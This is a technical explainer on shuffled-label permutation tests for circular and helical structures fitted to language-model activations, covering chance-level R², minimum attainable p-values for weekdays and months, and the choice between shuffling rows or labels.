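# Permutation and shuffled-label tests for circles and helices fitted to neural network activations

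## How a shuffled-label test of a fitted circle or helix works

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an activation or hidden state. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the activations for a family of related words form a cloud of points, which may have a shape such as a circle or a helix.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that three mid-sized models place the integers from 0 to 99 on a helix, a curve that circles around a line while advancing along it. In both cases the researchers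 know beforehand which value each activation stands for, such as Tuesday, April or 37, and this value is the activation's label. The claim is that labels predict where the points lie, so someone who knows Tuesday's angle on an ideal circle should also know roughly where to find Tuesday's point.

A circle or helix can fit well by chance, especially with only seven points. To measure how often this happens, a researcher can run a shuffled-label test, a kind of permutation test, by repeatedly shuffling the labels among the points, refitting the same shape, and counting how often the shuffled fit is as good as the true one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the idea to Ronald Fisher in 1935, who assumed that researchers would try every possible rearrangement. They credit Dwass in 1957 with the first study of using a random selection of rearrangements.

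### Two regressions and their scores

Number the labels a = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let T be the period: 7 for days, 12 for months. Label a then has the angle 2πa/T. Let y(a) be the activation for label a after subtracting the mean of all the activations, a step called centring. The encoding fit predicts activations from labels:

y(a) ≈ u cos(2πa/T) + v sin(2πa/T)

Here u and v are vectors with the same dimension as an activation, and least squares picks the pair that gives the smallest total squared error. For a helix, the researcher adds a third term, w(a − ā), where ā is the mean label, so that the curve also moves along w at a constant rate as the label a increases. The two-term formula traces an ellipse, which is a circle only when u and v are perpendicular and equal in length, so the name "circle fit" is not strictly accurate.

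Kantamneni and Tegmark use a helix with up to four periods at once (2, 5, 10 and 100), which share a single linear term. Before the regression, they project each activation onto 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

The score is R², the share of variance around the mean that the fit explains. With ŷ(a) for the predicted point,

R² = 1 − Σ‖y(a) − ŷ(a)‖² / Σ‖y(a)‖²

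where both sums run over all the points and the squared lengths add up the errors of every coordinate. Legendre (2008), in *Studying beta diversity*, a methods paper for ecologists, gives the same pooled ratio for a table with many response variables. If the regression runs on principal components, the denominator contains only the variance that those components retain, and two scores are comparable only when they share a denominator.

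The decoding fit runs the other way and predicts the label's position on a unit circle from the activation. Engels and colleagues call theirs a circular probe. They take the first five principal components z(a) of the activations and look for the matrix P, two rows by five columns, that minimises

Σ‖P z(a) − c(a)‖², with c(a) = (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

This probe was built to edit the model's activations, not to test significance, but it has an R² like any other regression: 1 − Σ‖c(a) − P z(a)‖² / Σ‖c(a)‖². It needs no constant term if the activations are centred and every day appears equally often, because the cosines and sines then average to zero.

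The two scores can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a ring of a hundred integers accounts for a tenth of the variance in the activations, and the rest is unrelated to the ring. The encoding R² is then about 0.1, but the decoding R² is close to 1 if the ring's plane lies within the chosen components, because the regression stretches the plane's two directions and ignores the others. The decoding score therefore doesn't measure how prominent the circle is.

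### The steps of the test

With one activation per label, the procedure is this.

1. Fix the fit in advance: the periods, the number of components and the score. Run it with the true labels and record R².
2. Leave the points where they are and assign the n labels to them in random order.
3. Redo every part of the fit that used the labels, starting with the regression coefficients, and record the new R².
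4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores. Together they form the null distribution.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one. Call that count b. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

When each day appears in dozens of prompts, it also matters a great deal whether the researcher shuffles days or prompts.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. The coefficients need to be refitted after each shuffle, but the principal components don't, because they were found without the labels. Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels but keeps the u and v fitted to the true ones. The predicted points are then the right set of points in the wrong order. Averaged over all orders, they have no correlation with the real points, so the prediction error is the total variance plus the variance of the predictions. The mean shuffled R² is therefore exactly minus the true R².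 For seven days and a true R² of 0.40, the shuffled scores centre on −0.40, which makes the true score look much better than chance. With refitting, they centre on 0.33, as the derivation below shows, and 0.40 looks unremarkable. For the same reason, any choice of layer, plane or period that depended on the labels needs to be repeated for each shuffle.

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) applies both versions of the test to real data. It studies a direction in language-model activations that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles, using 75 roles in five levels of 15. One test keeps each role's position on the fitted axis and shuffles the level labels. Another shuffles the labels and rebuilds the axis from each shuffled set, 20,000 times. The test with the fixed axis gave strong evidence that the levels come in order. The test with the rebuilt axis gave weaker evidence, because part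 of the order came from using the roles at the two ends to define the axis.

Other recent work on learned representations uses the same procedure. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) keeps its vectors fixed, shuffles the labels 2,000 times for one of its measures and uses the p-value formula of step 5. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reruns its whole model on label-shuffled data. It does this because its accuracy and overlap scores, like in-sample R², cannot be negative and so average above zero even when there is nothing to find.

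### Why the p-value is never zero

If the labels are unrelated to the positions, the true labeling is one more random labeling, and its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 scores. Ignoring ties, the probability that at most b of the shuffled scores equal or exceed the true score is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the true labeling, p is 0.001.

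The alternative formula b/B gives a p-value of zero when b is zero. Phipson and Smyth found that formula, or its equivalent, throughout published genomics software. They object that a complete list of rearrangements includes the original one, which ties with itself, so a full enumeration can never return zero, and looking at fewer rearrangements cannot make the evidence stronger. They also calculated that, with B shuffles, a test that uses b/B at the level α rejects a true null hypothesis with probability (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where the brackets round down. For 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, that is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, nearly double the intended rate. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them. Someone who tests for a circle at every layer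 of a model, or in a thousand clusters of features, faces a similar problem.

The true score belongs in the pool with the shuffled scores because a p-value only has to be valid when the null hypothesis holds, and in that case the true score also comes from the null distribution. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), a blog post that defends the formula, relays Pesarin and Salmaso's objection that if the effect is real, the true score does not come from the null distribution and should not be pooled with the shuffled ones. That objection is fair if the goal is to estimate the null distribution.

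The seven days of the week have only 7! = 5,040 possible orders, so a laptop can fit all of them in seconds without random sampling. The p-value is then the number of orders, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true order, divided by 5,040. Twelve months have 479,001,600 orders, which is feasible with some effort, but a hundred integers have about 10¹⁵⁸, so their orders must be sampled. If random draws may repeat, the estimate (1 + b)/(1 + B), where b of the B shuffles score at least as high as the true order, is slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth put the excess at about 2 per cent for a p-value of 0.05 when there are 1,000 other distinct scores, but it can be large when there are few. Rotating or reflecting the whole circle doesn't change the score, so there are fewer distinct scores than orders. For small label sets, this sets a minimum p-value that more shuffles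 cannot lower.

The set of permitted shuffles matters as well as their number. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves that the test keeps its error rate if the shuffles form a mathematical group, meaning that the set contains the original order, the reverse of every shuffle in it, and the result of doing any two in succession. Without that structure, the test can be far too lenient or far too strict. A researcher might throw out every shuffle that leaves some day in its own place because it seems "not random enough". The remaining set is not a group, because it lacks the original order. The paper's own example is the balanced permutation, which several papers adopted for its intuitive appeal and which makes false positives more common.

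### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to where the points lie. This means that, given the positions of the n points, all n! ways of assigning the labels to them were equally likely.

The null hypothesis concerns how labels are paired with points, not the shape the points form. Seven points could form a regular heptagon with the days around it in the order Monday, Thursday, Saturday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, and the null hypothesis could still be true. Shuffling the labels doesn't move the points, so checking whether they form a ring, whatever the order of the labels, requires a different test. A low p-value doesn't establish a circle either. It is evidence that position depends on the label in a way that a circle fit picks up, and an arc or a line with the labels in the right order may also produce a low p-value.

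The shuffles are a fair comparison if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that shuffling leaves their joint distribution unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) states this condition for a simpler problem, comparing k model outputs from before a change to the input with k from after it. If the change makes no difference, all 2k outputs come from the same distribution, and every ordering of them is equally probable.

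Exchangeability is harder to justify for weekdays, because nobody assigned the labels at random. In a drug trial, the experimenter randomly assigns patients to groups, and that justifies exchangeability. A language model acquired its seven weekday points in a single training run, and "Friday" differs from "Tuesday" in many ways besides its place in the week, such as how often people write it. Exchangeability therefore has to follow from the null hypothesis that nothing about a label influences where its point lies. This is a strong hypothesis, and it can be false for reasons unrelated to the calendar. If a researcher suspects such a reason, one remedy is to shuffle only within groups of similar labels.

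The condition can also fail when some points are measured less precisely than others. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, points out that permutation tests lose their justification when the objects have unequal weights, as regions or documents do when they aggregate different amounts of data, because the lighter ones scatter more. The same happens with activations if Thursday's point is an average over 500 sentences and Friday's is an average over five. Friday's point will tend to lie further out whatever the geometry, so the two are not interchangeable even under the null hypothesis. Using the same number of prompts for each label avoids the problem.

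### The score that chance alone produces

When labels and positions are unrelated, the R² of an in-sample fit, averaged over all labelings, has a simple exact value that takes a few lines to derive.

Let Y be the matrix whose rows are the n centred activations, and let H be the n × n matrix that projects onto the span of the p linearly independent, centred basis functions of the label. For a circle, these functions are the cosine and the sine, so p = 2. Then R² = tr(YᵀHY)/tr(YᵀY), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Shuffling the labels rearranges the rows and columns of H but doesn't change Y, so replacing H in this formula with its average over all n! shuffles gives the average R².

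That average treats all labels alike. It has a single value everywhere on the diagonal and another single value everywhere off it. The trace of a projection equals the number of dimensions it projects onto, so the diagonal value is p/n. The basis functions are centred, so every row sums to zero, and each off-diagonal entry must be −p/(n(n − 1)). The matrix with those entries is p/(n − 1) times the matrix that subtracts the mean. Applied to activations that already have mean zero, it just multiplies by p/(n − 1). So

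mean R² over all labelings = p/(n − 1)

The positions of the points have dropped out entirely.

A case small enough to check by hand has four labels at quarter turns, T = 4. The fit then depends only on which points end up opposite each other, and each opposite pair contributes half its squared distance to the explained variance. Four points have three such pairings. For points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a straight line, the pairings give R² of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0, and for the corners of a square they give 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets average 2/3, which is p/(n − 1) for p = 2 and n = 4. (The straight line reaches 1.0 in an order that runs out along it and back again, which the formula fits as a completely flattened ellipse.)

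Published results agree with the derivation. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review the RV coefficient, a measure of association between two data tables. They give its mean under permutation as √(βₓβᵧ)/(n − 1), where each β measures how many dimensions a table effectively fills. For a table of p orthonormal basis functions, βₓ is p, and rescaling RV to R² cancels the other β and leaves p/(n − 1). Bavaud obtains the same mean by averaging over random rotations instead of shuffles. Adjusted R², in the form Legendre gives, is zero exactly when R² equals p/(n − 1), so it measures fit relative to the chance level. It doesn't measure how widely the shuffled scores spread, so the shuffles are still needed for that.

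A decoding fit instead predicts the cosine and sine of the label from k components of the activations. The same algebra gives an average of k/(n − 1), as long as k is below n. The table lists the averages for the fits above, with one activation per label.

| Fit | Points, n | Independent regressors | Mean shuffled R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle, encoding | 7 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Month circle, encoding | 12 | 2 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
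| Integer helix, periods 2, 5, 10, 100 | 100 | 8 | 8/99 = 0.08 |
| Weekday circle, decoding from 5 components | 7 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Month circle, decoding from 5 components | 12 | 5 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

The helix has nine terms, but the sine with period 2 is zero at every integer, so only eight count. The most worrying row is the weekday decoding fit. With five components and seven points, a random assignment of day names explains 83 per cent of the variance on average, and with six components every assignment explains all of it. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to a few components to avoid overfitting, and they trained the probe on 49 prompts. Those prompts contain only seven different days, however, and how much the repeats help depends on how much the points for the same day vary. These averages don't apply to R² on held-out labels, which tends to fall below zero when the labels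 are unrelated to the activations.

### Real activations and simulated noise

Simulating a threshold by fitting circles to random points with the right number of coordinates may give a badly wrong spread of scores, though it looks simpler than shuffling labels. The average score will still be correct, since p/(n − 1) holds for any geometry.

Fitting a circle to seven points of independent Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions gives an R² with mean 0.333 and standard deviation 0.004, by direct calculation. The standard deviation is this small because chance variation in the fit averages out across the dimensions. A score of 0.35 is almost four standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who used this noise to set the threshold would conclude that there was a circle. But real activations for related words are seldom spread so evenly across dimensions. If all seven points instead lie in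 one plane, on a regular heptagon, the mean over the 5,040 possible orders of the labels is again 0.333, but the standard deviation is 0.18, roughly forty times larger, and 0.35 is unremarkable.

In Bavaud's formulas, the spread depends on an effective dimensionality ν, which is 1 if the points lie along a line and n − 1 if they vary equally in every available direction. Rescaled to R², his variance under random rotation is proportional to (n − 1 − ν)/ν, so it falls to zero as ν approaches n − 1. (For the heptagon it gives a standard deviation of 0.15, so rotations and shuffles do not agree exactly at this size.) High-dimensional noise has ν close to n − 1, so thresholds from it are too low for points that vary mainly in a few directions. Noise with too few dimensions gives thresholds that are too high.

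Shuffling the labels avoids the need to simulate noise with the right covariance, which is hard to estimate from seven points. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) similarly shuffles the sequence of word embeddings in a text. This changes only their order and preserves the covariance matrix, all the principal components and the distribution of values along each component. Shuffling weekday labels likewise leaves every distance between points unchanged, including distances to outliers.

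## The seven weekdays: counting every order

With one activation per weekday, the p-value from the shuffled-label test can't be lower than 1/360, or about 0.0028, because many of the 5,040 possible orders give exactly the same R². This limit holds however well a circle fits the days.

Researchers usually get one point per day by averaging activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) put all seven days into the same 20 sentence templates and averaged the activations for each day. They also took about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that end in a weekday and found that activations for a single day scatter by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of that scatter comes from the preceding text, which moves all seven days together. When they swapped only the weekday in each excerpt and subtracted the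 mean of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. Using the same templates for every day means the preceding text shifts all seven averages equally, so centring removes the shift.

The points can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Engels and colleagues found their GPT-2 weekday circle among such features. A GPT-2 autoencoder with 768 features has a single weekday feature, which responds to all seven days. One with 98,304 features has ten, seven of which respond to one day each, and the directions of those seven can serve as the points. Autoencoders of other sizes add more single-day features, which cluster by day. Pooling them gives more points but still only seven labels.

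### Why labelings tie in groups of 14

Starting the week on another day rotates the circle, and running the week backwards reflects it. A short calculation shows why neither changes R².

Write θ for 2π/7. In the encoding fit, the projection matrix H has the entry (2/7)cos((a − b)θ) for labels a and b, so all that matters is how far apart two days are, counted the short way round the week. The seven days form 21 pairs: seven are one day apart, seven are two days apart and seven are three days apart. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the sums of squared distances between the points in those three sets of pairs. For centred points the total variance term Σ‖y‖² equals (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/7. Rewriting the products of activations in tr(YᵀHY) as squared distances then gives

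R² = −2(S₁ cos θ + S₂ cos 2θ + S₃ cos 3θ) / (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)

≈ (−1.25 S₁ + 0.45 S₂ + 1.80 S₃) / (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)

A labeling scores well if it puts neighbouring days close together and days three apart far from each other. Seven starting days and two directions give 14 labelings with identical S₁, S₂ and S₃, so the 5,040 labelings give only 360 distinct orders. The true labeling always ties with its 13 equivalents, so the smallest possible p-value is 14/5,040 = 1/360. The same ties occur in a decoding fit, since rotating or reflecting the target circle leaves the squared errors unchanged.

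For n labels the number of distinct orders is n!/(2n), or (n − 1)!/2.

| Labels, n | Example | Distinct orders | Smallest attainable p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Seasons | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Any five labels | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 | Any six labels | 60 | 0.017 |
| 7 | Weekdays | 360 | 0.0028 |
| 8 | Compass points | 2,520 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | Months | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 |

With only four or five labels, the p-value of a permutation test can never get as low as the conventional threshold of 0.05. Even if a model placed the four seasons in the right order at the corners of a square, the p-value would be 1/3.

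Random sampling can hide this limit. On average, one shuffle in 360 reproduces the true order or one of its equivalents, so about three of 999 random shuffles should tie with it. About 6 per cent of the time none does, and the formula (1 + b)/(1 + B) gives 0.001, which is lower than a complete enumeration could give. Rounding error can have a similar effect. Equivalent orders have the same R² in theory, but a computer may return values that differ in the sixteenth decimal place, so comparisons with the true score need a small tolerance. It is simpler to hold Monday fixed and list the 720 orders of the other six days, which include each circular order once forwards and once backwards.

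The number of tied orders depends on the shape. A helix fit adds a term that is linear in the label, so the starting day affects the score, and only reversing the order leaves it unchanged. Seven days therefore have 2,520 distinct orders.

Letting the fit choose its frequency has the opposite effect, leaving fewer distinct orders. Seven points allow three frequencies, with the angle advancing by one, two or three sevenths of a turn per day. At two sevenths, the days run around the ring as Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. If a researcher fits all three frequencies and keeps the best, multiplying every label by the same number from 1 to 6 and taking the remainder after division by seven can only swap the frequencies, so the best score stays the same. Combined with the seven starting days, this gives groups of 42 orders with the same best score. Only 120 distinct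 orders remain, and the smallest attainable p-value is 1/120, or 0.0083. Keeping the best frequency also raises the scores that shuffled labels get, because the three frequencies together account for all six dimensions that seven centred points can occupy. Their R² values therefore add up to 1 under every labeling, and the largest is at least 1/3. Fixing the period at seven days in advance avoids both problems.

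### Some arrangements worked through

If the points form a regular heptagon with the days in calendar order around it, R² is 1 and p is 1/360. If the model instead has Tuesday and Wednesday swapped, the three sums for a heptagon of radius 1 change as follows.

| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in order | 5.27 | 17.12 | 26.61 | 1.00 |
| Two neighbours exchanged | 8.65 | 16.45 | 23.90 | 0.81 |

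The calendar order now scores 0.81. The order that follows the points around the heptagon scores 1. Swapping two neighbours in that order gives seven other orders, including the calendar order, which all score 0.81. Every other order scores lower, so p is 8/360, or 0.022. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a perfect ring therefore multiplies the p-value by eight, but it stays below 0.05.

At the other extreme, suppose all seven points are equally far from each other, which is possible in six or more dimensions. Then S₁, S₂ and S₃ are equal under every labeling, so R² is always exactly 1/3 and p is 1.

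Real activations may mix the two arrangements. If a tenth of the variance lies in a perfect calendar-ordered heptagon and the rest lies in an equidistant arrangement in other dimensions, R² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.40. The next-best order scores 0.38, so p is 1/360, the same as for the pure heptagon. Because the p-value depends only on rank, a ring can get the smallest possible p-value even if it accounts for only a small part of the variance between the days.

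Seven evenly spaced points in calendar order along a straight line give R² = 0.66. As in the earlier example with four points, an order that runs out along the line and back again scores higher, here 0.99, so the calendar order can't rank first.

### Published tests with few labelings

The same limit appears in linguistics. A subject, an object and a verb can go in six orders, and linking the orders that differ by one swap of neighbours forms a hexagon. Franco-Sánchez, Martí-Llobet and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2024), in *Swap distance minimization beyond entropy minimization in word order variation*, tested whether the orders that languages use most lie close together on this hexagon. Their score is the average number of swaps between two orders, weighted by how often each order occurs, and one of their tests shuffles the six frequencies among the corners. There are 720 possible shuffles and the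 hexagon has 12 symmetries, so p can't be lower than 12/720 = 1/60, the table's value for six labels. For structures with four elements, which have 24 possible orders, they give the minimum as about 8 × 10⁻²³.

Ties in the data can raise the minimum p-value further. In a corpus of Malayalam, two of the six orders never occur, and swapping their two zeros changes nothing, so the minimum becomes 1/30. The observed p-value equalled this minimum, but it was no longer significant after a Holm correction over 15 datasets, a standard adjustment for running many tests.

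None of the ten datasets with three-element structures could have survived Holm's correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value among those ten by at least ten, which gives at least 10/60, or about 0.17. Franco-Sánchez and colleagues found stronger evidence by pooling the datasets. The average distance was below its shuffled expectation in 11 of the 15 datasets, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test across all 15 gave p = 0.006. This p-value is probably too low, because some of the datasets count the same languages in different units and are not independent.

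A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A perfect weekday circle has a p-value of 1/360, so its corrected p-value stays at or below 0.05 for up to 18 tests. Testing each layer of a 32-layer model separately would raise the corrected p-value to 0.089.

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, worked with only three labels. The study samples posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and sorts them into three age groups: up to 2 hours old, 3 to 8 hours, and 12 to 24 hours. One test examined whether the distances between the groups' average embeddings follow a consistent order. Three labels can be reassigned in six ways, so the smallest p-value is 1/6, and Kopteva states outright that the test cannot reach 0.05. The three statistics gave p-values of 0.33, 1 and 0.67. (A circle fit would be even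 less use here, since three points always fit a circle perfectly.)

The study had 210 usable observations, but each reassignment applied to all of them at once, so the number of observations did not affect the minimum p-value. Likewise, using more prompts per weekday makes the averages more accurate but does not add labels. Kopteva also tested the pattern another way, by taking the most common distance ordering in April and looking for it in May. That ordering occurred in 25 of 104 observations in April but only 11 of 106 in May, fewer than the one in six expected by chance. Because this test used new observations and a pattern chosen in advance, it was not limited by having only three labels. The closest equivalent for weekdays is to look for the same order in another model.

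### The calendar order in three models

Gupta and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted smooth closed curves through the average activations for the seven days. As a check, they computed the shortest round trip through all seven points, using distances in the full activation space. For every curve they fitted, this route visited the days in calendar order.

They used this to check the curve, but it can also serve as a significance test. A round trip has no starting point or direction, so seven points have 360 possible round trips, the same as the number of distinct orders in a circle fit. If the labels were unrelated to the positions, the calendar order would be the shortest with probability 1/360. Round-trip length uses only the distances between neighbours, while R² uses all 21 pairs, so the order with the shortest round trip may not have the highest R².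 An advantage of round-trip length over R² is that it doesn't assume even spacing.

The days are spaced fairly evenly in Llama. In the plane that best separates them, neighbouring days are between 44.5° and 59.6° apart, compared with 51.4° in a regular heptagon. The researchers chose that plane for this separation, so the angles are weak evidence of how prominent the ring is in the full space.

Multiplying the three models' probabilities together, which gives about one in 47 million, would overstate the evidence because the models learned from similar kinds of text. If some property of the words other than their place in the week happened to arrange them in calendar order in one model, it would probably do so in the others. Agreement between layers is even weaker evidence. In Llama the days keep their calendar order at every layer, but each layer builds on the output of the one before it.

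### Predicting a day left out of the fit

Leave-one-out testing is a different way to check a circle. The researcher fits the circle to six days, uses it to identify the seventh from its activation, and repeats this for each day. The score is the number of days identified correctly, out of seven.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, did this in six models. Their probe, which they had developed to read integers from activations, computes a score for every candidate label. The scores must follow a set of sine waves whose frequencies, phases and amplitudes are adjusted in training. This constraint makes the method possible with so few examples, because a sine wave fitted to six labels also has a value at the missing one. They compared the probe with an earlier one that also uses sine waves but enforces them less strictly.

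| Labels | Earlier probe, correct in each of six models | New probe, correct in each of six models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weekdays | 4, 6, 5, 5, 7, 3 | 6 in all six |
| 12 months | 6, 6, 5, 9, 10, 6 | 11 in all six |

The new probe's errors were all on the first item of the list, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect that the probe fails on whichever item is labeled zero. If so, it can get at most six of the seven days right. The table also gives each probe's best held-out accuracy, which is somewhat optimistic if the researchers chose the settings by their accuracy on the same seven days.

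Random guessing among the seven days would get at least six out of seven right about 5 times in 100,000. That figure assumes seven independent guesses, each with a one-in-seven chance of being correct, and neither assumption is safe. The guesses may not be independent, because any two of the seven fits share five of their six training days. The chance of a correct answer when there is no circle also depends on details of the fit, and the equidistant points show by how much.

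Suppose a researcher tests the circular probe, the least-squares decoding fit, on seven equidistant points, holding out each day in turn. The researcher first subtracts the mean of all seven activations, then fits without a constant term. With six training days and six dimensions, the probe matches the training days exactly. The seven centred activations add up to zero, so the held-out activation is minus the sum of the other six. Because the probe is linear, its prediction is minus the sum of the other six days' positions on the unit circle. All seven positions also add up to zero, so the prediction is exactly right. The probe therefore gets 7 out of 7 with the days in any order. The same happens with almost any seven points in six or more dimensions, because the mean leaks information about the held-out day.

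Now suppose the researcher computes the mean from the six training days alone and includes a constant term. The held-out point is equally far from all the others, so relative to their mean it lies at right angles to every direction in which they differ. The smallest coefficients that fit the training days therefore predict the average of the six training positions, which lies across the circle's center from the missing day. The score is 0 out of 7, again for every order. The points are the same in both cases and contain no information about the calendar.

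Štefánik and colleagues trained a classifier with penalties on large weights, so neither calculation describes their result. But the calculations do show that the chance level isn't necessarily one in seven. A researcher can find the chance level by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole leave-one-out procedure for every order. In the leaky version, every order would score 7 out of 7, giving p = 1 and revealing the fault. In a sound version, the p-value would be the share of orders that score at least as high as the calendar order. It would tend to be coarser than a p-value based on R², because the score can take only eight values.

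The two methods complement each other. With seven points, a shuffled-label test of R² can show at most that the calendar order fits better than the other 359. It may do so even if the fit isn't accurate enough to locate a held-out day. Leave-one-out accuracy measures how well held-out days are located, but doesn't by itself provide a null distribution.

### Between the days

Neither method tests the parts of the circle between the days. Even holding out a day only tests whether the fit predicts the activation for one of the seven. The smooth curve in a plot of the weekday circle comes from the fitted formula, and the model might not use the points between, say, Tuesday and Wednesday.

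Gupta and colleagues tested this by moving activations along their fitted curve at an early layer and measuring the effect on later layers. A small move along the curve had a larger effect between days than at the days themselves, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The models' responses therefore changed in roughly seven steps, most clearly in Llama and Mistral.

They also looked for what the positions between days might represent. Time of day was the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that phrases for early and late times shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama, but it was at most 6.3°, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of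 the same length in a direction off the ring changed it by between one and two hours.

They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They treat the sensitivity measurements cautiously, because low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a model normally produces. If they are right, the calendar order is still real and the shuffled-label test would still return 1/360, because it uses only the seven points.

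## Weekday prompts: which rows may be shuffled

A dataset of activations usually has many rows for each day because researchers run many prompts. Engels and colleagues fitted their circular probe to 49 weekday prompts, so one could test that fit by shuffling either the 49 rows or the seven day names. The two shuffles test different hypotheses, and the R² expected by chance can be eight times higher under one than under the other.

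### The probe and the patch

The prompts are simple calendar arithmetic problems, such as "Two days from Monday is". The weekday set combines seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, which makes 49 prompts, and the month set combines 12 starting months with durations of one to twelve months, which makes 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so the later experiments use the two larger models.

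The activations come from the position of the starting day ("Monday" in the example). They also vary with the duration, which comes earlier in the sentence. At each layer, the researchers fitted the probe to five principal components to find a plane where the days should lie on a circle.

They then edited the activations to test whether the model uses that plane. To replace Monday with Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's ideal point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. If the edit works, the model should favour "Sunday" over "Wednesday". The score is the original answer's logit (the model's raw score for a possible next word) minus the new answer's logit, so a negative score means the model favours the new answer. Six substitute days for each of 49 prompts give 294 edits, and the month prompts give 1,584.

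The three baselines were copying all five components from a prompt with the other day, copying the whole activation, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, editing the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than copying the five components. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the end of the prompt. The circle and five-component edits aren't quite comparable, though, because only the circle edit removes whatever else the activation contains about Monday.

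Another result suggests that the probe picked up some details specific to the layer it was fitted to. A probe fitted at layer 8 of Mistral scored −2.58 there but 0.03 at layer 6, so on average it no longer changed the answer. A probe restricted to the weekday plane from the same paper's autoencoder search scored −2.01 at layer 8 and −2.32 at layer 6.

Engels and colleagues report no shuffled-label fit. Whether five components are few enough to prevent overfitting depends on what counts as a row.

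### Shuffling rows and shuffling days

A row-level shuffle randomly reassigns the 49 day labels, so the seven Monday prompts get a mixture of day names. Its null hypothesis is that the activations contain no information about the day. That is false before the model has computed anything, because the activation at "Monday" starts as the model's stored vector for that word. The test would reject the null hypothesis just as firmly if the seven days were represented by seven random vectors.

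A label-level shuffle permutes the seven day names once and applies the result to every prompt, so all the Monday prompts might be relabeled Thursday. The activations still separate the days, and only the order of the days around the circle changes. This is therefore the shuffle that tests whether the days lie in calendar order.

The two chance levels follow from a short calculation. For a row-level shuffle, the formula k/(n − 1) applies with k = 5 components and n = 49 rows, so the mean R² is 5/48, or about 0.10. (This assumes that the probe has an intercept or that the activations are centred.)

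For a label-level shuffle, let ηⱼ be the share of component j's variance that comes from differences between the averages for the seven days. The rest comes from differences between prompts with the same day.

1. Principal components are uncorrelated across the prompts, so the probe's R² is the sum of what the components explain separately.
2. The probe's target, the cosine and sine of the day's angle, is the same for every prompt with that day. Centred patterns of this kind fill a space of six dimensions.
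3. Averaged over all 5,040 orders, the target is spread evenly over those six dimensions. A component that varies only with the day therefore explains one sixth of it, and component j explains ηⱼ/6.

The mean R² is then (η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + η₄ + η₅)/6. If all five components vary only with the day, it is 5/6, or 0.83. If two vary only with the day and three vary only with the duration, it is 2/6. As a check, pure-noise components have an expected η of 6/48 each, so the formula again gives 5/48.

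| Probe | Mean R², rows shuffled | Mean R², labels shuffled, if components vary only with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 2 components | 2/48 = 0.04 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Weekdays, 5 components | 5/48 = 0.10 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Weekdays, 6 components | 6/48 = 0.13 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Months, 5 components | 5/143 = 0.03 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

With five components that vary only with the day, no order of the days can score below 0.5. Scores from row-level shuffles have a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so a probe fitted to the seven days in an arbitrary order would typically score well above every row-level shuffle.

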